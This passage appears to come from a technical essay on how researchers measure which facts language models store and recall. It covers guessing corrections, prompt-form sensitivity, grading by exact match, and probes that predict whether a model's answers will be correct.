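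The difference between common and rare facts is harder to explain this way. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages, and it recalled 84.6% of those. For the least visited pages, it had encoded 94.5% of facts and recalled 63.3% of those. Rare facts therefore seem to be much harder to recall than to complete in context, unless the context helps the model guess them.

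### Could the models have guessed from the context?

The encoding tests supply about 100 words of text, which may contain clues, so Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to select the facts and told it to reject guessable answers, such as "South Africa" when the text reads "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". Further checks for uniqueness and difficulty left 12,031 of 33,709 candidate answers. The researchers also switched thinking off during these tests so that models could not work out an answer step by step.

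Sampling eight answers excludes most random guesses. A model with a 25% chance of guessing right each time would pass a test only about 3% of the time. But a model that makes the same correct guess every time will always pass. One example in the instructions describes an American novelist who won the National Book Award, and then a book that was a finalist for "the 2003 ___". The instructions give "Pulitzer Prize for Fiction" as a suitable answer because it is unique. A separate check was meant to remove easy guesses, but a model could well give this answer eight times without having stored the fact.

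The manual check would not have caught such cases. The researchers reviewed the facts for which four leading models all failed at least one question, and 50 more that three of the four got wrong. Reviewing failures can reveal faulty questions that lower scores, but not easy questions that raise them.

They did not run a baseline that lacks the facts. Gemma 3 1B is a rough substitute, because it had the same clues and passed for only 14.3% of the facts. But a larger model may be much better at guessing from those clues. A closer control would put invented names into each passage and count how often the model still gives the original answer.

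Guessing could also make a fact the model never stored look like one it stored but can't recall. If a model guesses an answer from the passage but can't answer the short question, the study counts the fact as stored but not recalled. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking helps recall, but it has the same weakness, because facts that are easy to guess from a passage may also be easier to work out by reasoning.

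### Correcting a score for guesses

If we know how often a model guesses correctly, we can estimate how many facts it has stored. Let k be the share of facts that it has stored, and g the share of the *other* facts that it guesses correctly. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)g

which gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses correctly on a quarter of the facts it has not stored. Then the fraction of facts it has stored is k = (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47. Out of 100 facts, it has stored about 47 and guesses about 13 of the other 53 correctly. Subtracting 0.25 from 0.60 would give 0.35, which is too low because it deducts guesses for all 100 facts instead of only the 53 the model has not stored.

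The correction for guessing is small when accuracy is high. GPT-5 passed the encoding tests for 95.3% of the facts. If it correctly guessed a quarter of the facts it lacked, k would be 0.94, and if it correctly guessed half of them, k would be 0.91. The finding that it had encoded most of the tested facts therefore holds even if it guessed many of the others correctly. But if g were 0.9, k would fall to 0.53, so a baseline would still be useful.

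The formula assumes that every fact is either stored or not, that the model always answers correctly when it has stored the fact, and that the grading is accurate. It also requires g to apply to the facts this model lacks. A Naive Bayes score covers all the facts, including those the model has stored, so it can't simply be used as g. The facts a model lacks are often about obscure people, whose names may be more or less revealing than those of famous people.

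We also need a separate g for each relation. In this invented example, a model has stored 40% of the facts for two relations, but native languages are much easier to guess than birthplaces:

| Relation | True k | True g | Accuracy | Estimated k if g is 0.375 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Place of birth | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

Using the average g makes it look as if the model has stored eight times as many languages as birthplaces. The errors cancel in the overall average only because k is the same for both relations. If the model had stored 20% of the languages and 60% of the birthplaces, its average accuracy would be 0.69, and the average g would give an estimate of 0.50 instead of 0.40. El Hamdani and colleagues average over relations so that easy ones, such as languages spoken, don't inflate the total. This limits the weight of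 each relation, but the total still includes correct guesses.

For a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives g = 0.25. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) warns that models may beat this rate through shortcuts, and suggests checking for these by showing a model the options without the question. It also discusses deducting points for wrong answers to deter guessing, though this also rewards models for recognising what they don't know.

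Open questions have no such default rate, but invented names could be used to estimate one. *When the Text Is Silent* matched each of 995 public figures with up to four control names, including one that shared the first name and one that shared the surname. It scored the answers for these names against the real person's details. A factual probe could ask for the native language of an invented person with the same surname as a real one, and count how often the answer matches the real person's language. The probe would have to require an answer, whereas the study let models reply that the text did not give one. Names one letter different from a famous name would be less suitable, because the model may treat them as misspellings and recall the real person.

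The assumption that a model always gives the facts it has stored is probably the least realistic. If it misses a share m of them, accuracy becomes

a = k(1 − m) + (1 − k)g

With a = 0.60, g = 0.25 and m = 0.2, k is 0.64, which is higher than the accuracy. Accuracy can therefore understate how much a model knows, even when the model guesses a quarter of the unknown facts correctly.

### The same facts with a different request

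Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* how many stored facts a single form of question can miss. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on the capitals of invented countries. One copy first saw 1,000 capitals only as statements, while the other saw them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements of the form "The capital of X is Y".

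| Request for a new capital | Trained first on statements | Trained first on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned statements of the new capitals equally well. But someone who tested them only with "- Capital of X:", a form that appeared in neither copy's training, would conclude that one had learned almost all the capitals and the other had learned none.

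The first copy still scored 0.0% on this form after four times as much second-stage training on the facts. When the researchers replaced the hidden state just before the answer with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy rose to 96.3%. The model had stored the capitals, but this form of request had kept it from producing them.

In another experiment relevant to the dispute over tuned prompts, Jang and colleagues repeated the first stage with wrong answers, giving each country another country's capital. Accuracy on the new capitals averaged 68.1% over the two requests that end in a colon, compared with 1.2% after training on statements alone. The wrong answers could not have helped the model guess the new capitals, so the gain must have come from learning the form of the request.

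Researchers could use a similar control for tuned prompts by shuffling the training answers among the subjects. This would keep the frequency of each answer but break the link between names and answers. Any remaining gain could come from common answers, but not from clues in names.

These failures are probably much rarer for well-known facts in large models. Jang and colleagues used models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters and taught them mostly invented facts in a single form, whereas ordinary training text states a well-known fact in many ways. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones and found no significant difference in 104 tests, but the tests compared overall success rates, so recall of individual facts could still depend on the wording. The direction of the question did matter. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts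 when asked for the object, but 74% when asked for the subject.

### Right answers that the grader rejects

A model can also lose credit because its answer does not match the answer key exactly. In one of El Hamdani and colleagues' examples, a model answers that the Washington Square Arch is made of marble, but the key has "Tuckahoe marble". Their method, retrieval-constrained decoding, gives the model a list of exact names and lets it produce only tokens that continue one of them. For each question, the list contains every object that the knowledge base records for the relation.

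They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it gives. They also tested a list of 3.6 million entities, the same for every question, to separate the effect of exact names from that of a short list.

| Allowed answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Any text | 20.8% | 32.3% |
| 3.6 million entity names | 29.1% | 35.8% |
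| Objects of the relation | 33.0% | 46.0% |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary scoring underestimates what models know. The middle row supports this, because a list that long helps little with guessing. For the 70B model, however, the long list accounts for only 3.5 of the 13.7 points gained. The other 10.2 points come from narrowing the list to one relation, which indicates the type of answer needed and rules out many wrong answers. This may help the model retrieve facts it has stored, but it also makes guessing easier.

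The 5.1% majority baseline cannot show how much of the gain comes from guessing, because it does not use the subject. Static word vectors would be a better control, since fastText got 41.2% of LAMA right when choosing from lists of this kind. A more lenient grader avoids the problem by not restricting the model's answers. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model as a judge, which was more than 99% accurate and found many correct answers that exact matching had missed.

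### Predicting what a model knows from outside

All these tests require running the model. In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which facts a model would get right without running it on those facts. They used text-embedding models, separate networks that turn a sentence into a single vector.

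They first asked the language model yes-or-no questions about true statements, such as "Garifuna is a population of Guatemala". They then trained a linear classifier to predict from an embedding model's vector for a statement whether the language model had answered correctly, and tested it on other statements. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results for Linq, one of the best embedding models, on samples from two knowledge graphs, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

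| Model whose answers they predict | Dataset | Majority accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B hidden states, AUC / accuracy | Linq, AUC / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DBP100k | 67.2% | 0.61 / 73.5% | 0.65 / 73.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | DBP100k | 66.7% | 0.62 / 66.1% | 0.85 / 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | DBP100k | 69.5% | 0.59 / 73.5% | 0.82 / 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | YAGO310 | 68.0% | 0.59 / 67.6% | 0.69 / 65.2% |
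| GPT-4o-mini | YAGO310 | 52.9% | 0.80 / 70.3% | 0.83 / 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | YAGO310 | 51.2% | 0.67 / 59.5% | 0.64 / 60.3% |

The accuracy of about 90% on DBP100k is less impressive than it looks. For GPT-4o-mini, three other embedding models all score exactly 90.42%, although their AUCs range from 0.72 to 0.82. This suggests that their classifiers gave the same prediction for nearly every fact, and that this prediction was correct about 90% of the time, far more often than the majority baseline implies. AUC is more reliable because a constant prediction scores only 0.5. By that measure, Linq still predicts much better than chance. The method failed on Llama 3.3 70B, where the embeddings' AUCs were close to 0.5.

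These results make probes that use a model's own hidden states harder to interpret. *LLM Microscope* (2025) found that classifiers could predict whether an answer would be correct from the hidden states at its first token. This does not by itself show that the model has information about what it knows, because the question alone may be enough to predict much of the model's accuracy. Models tend to do better on famous subjects and easy relations. On both datasets, Linq, which had no access to Llama 3.1 8B, predicted which of Llama's answers were correct slightly better than Llama's own hidden states did. Both kinds of classifier also learn to predict correct answers, which include lucky guesses.

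*Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes this distinction explicit. It treats a hidden state h as a combination of two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

A model's hidden states can contain public information, which is about features of the question that any model could detect, such as its topic. They can also contain private information about what happens in that particular model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact. Researchers can test for private information by predicting whether a model answers correctly, first from its own hidden states and then from another model's. If the two predictions are equally accurate, the probe provides no evidence of private information. The comparison is most useful on questions that only one of the models answers correctly.

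A weak baseline that doesn't use hidden states can make them look more informative than they are. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used hidden states from the question and the first 48 tokens of the answer to predict whether the answer was correct. The probe reached an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the same text. But the probe did not beat every text-based classifier, and a fine-tuned language model did better than the word-based one. Some signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question, which remove differences in question difficulty.

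Gekhman and colleagues' probe also compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't explain the probe's success. An outside model could still rank the answers correctly if it had stored the fact itself. Linq, for instance, is built on Mistral 7B, a language model with its own factual knowledge, whereas Naive Bayes lacks the facts. Linq's success therefore does not show that the tested model was guessing.
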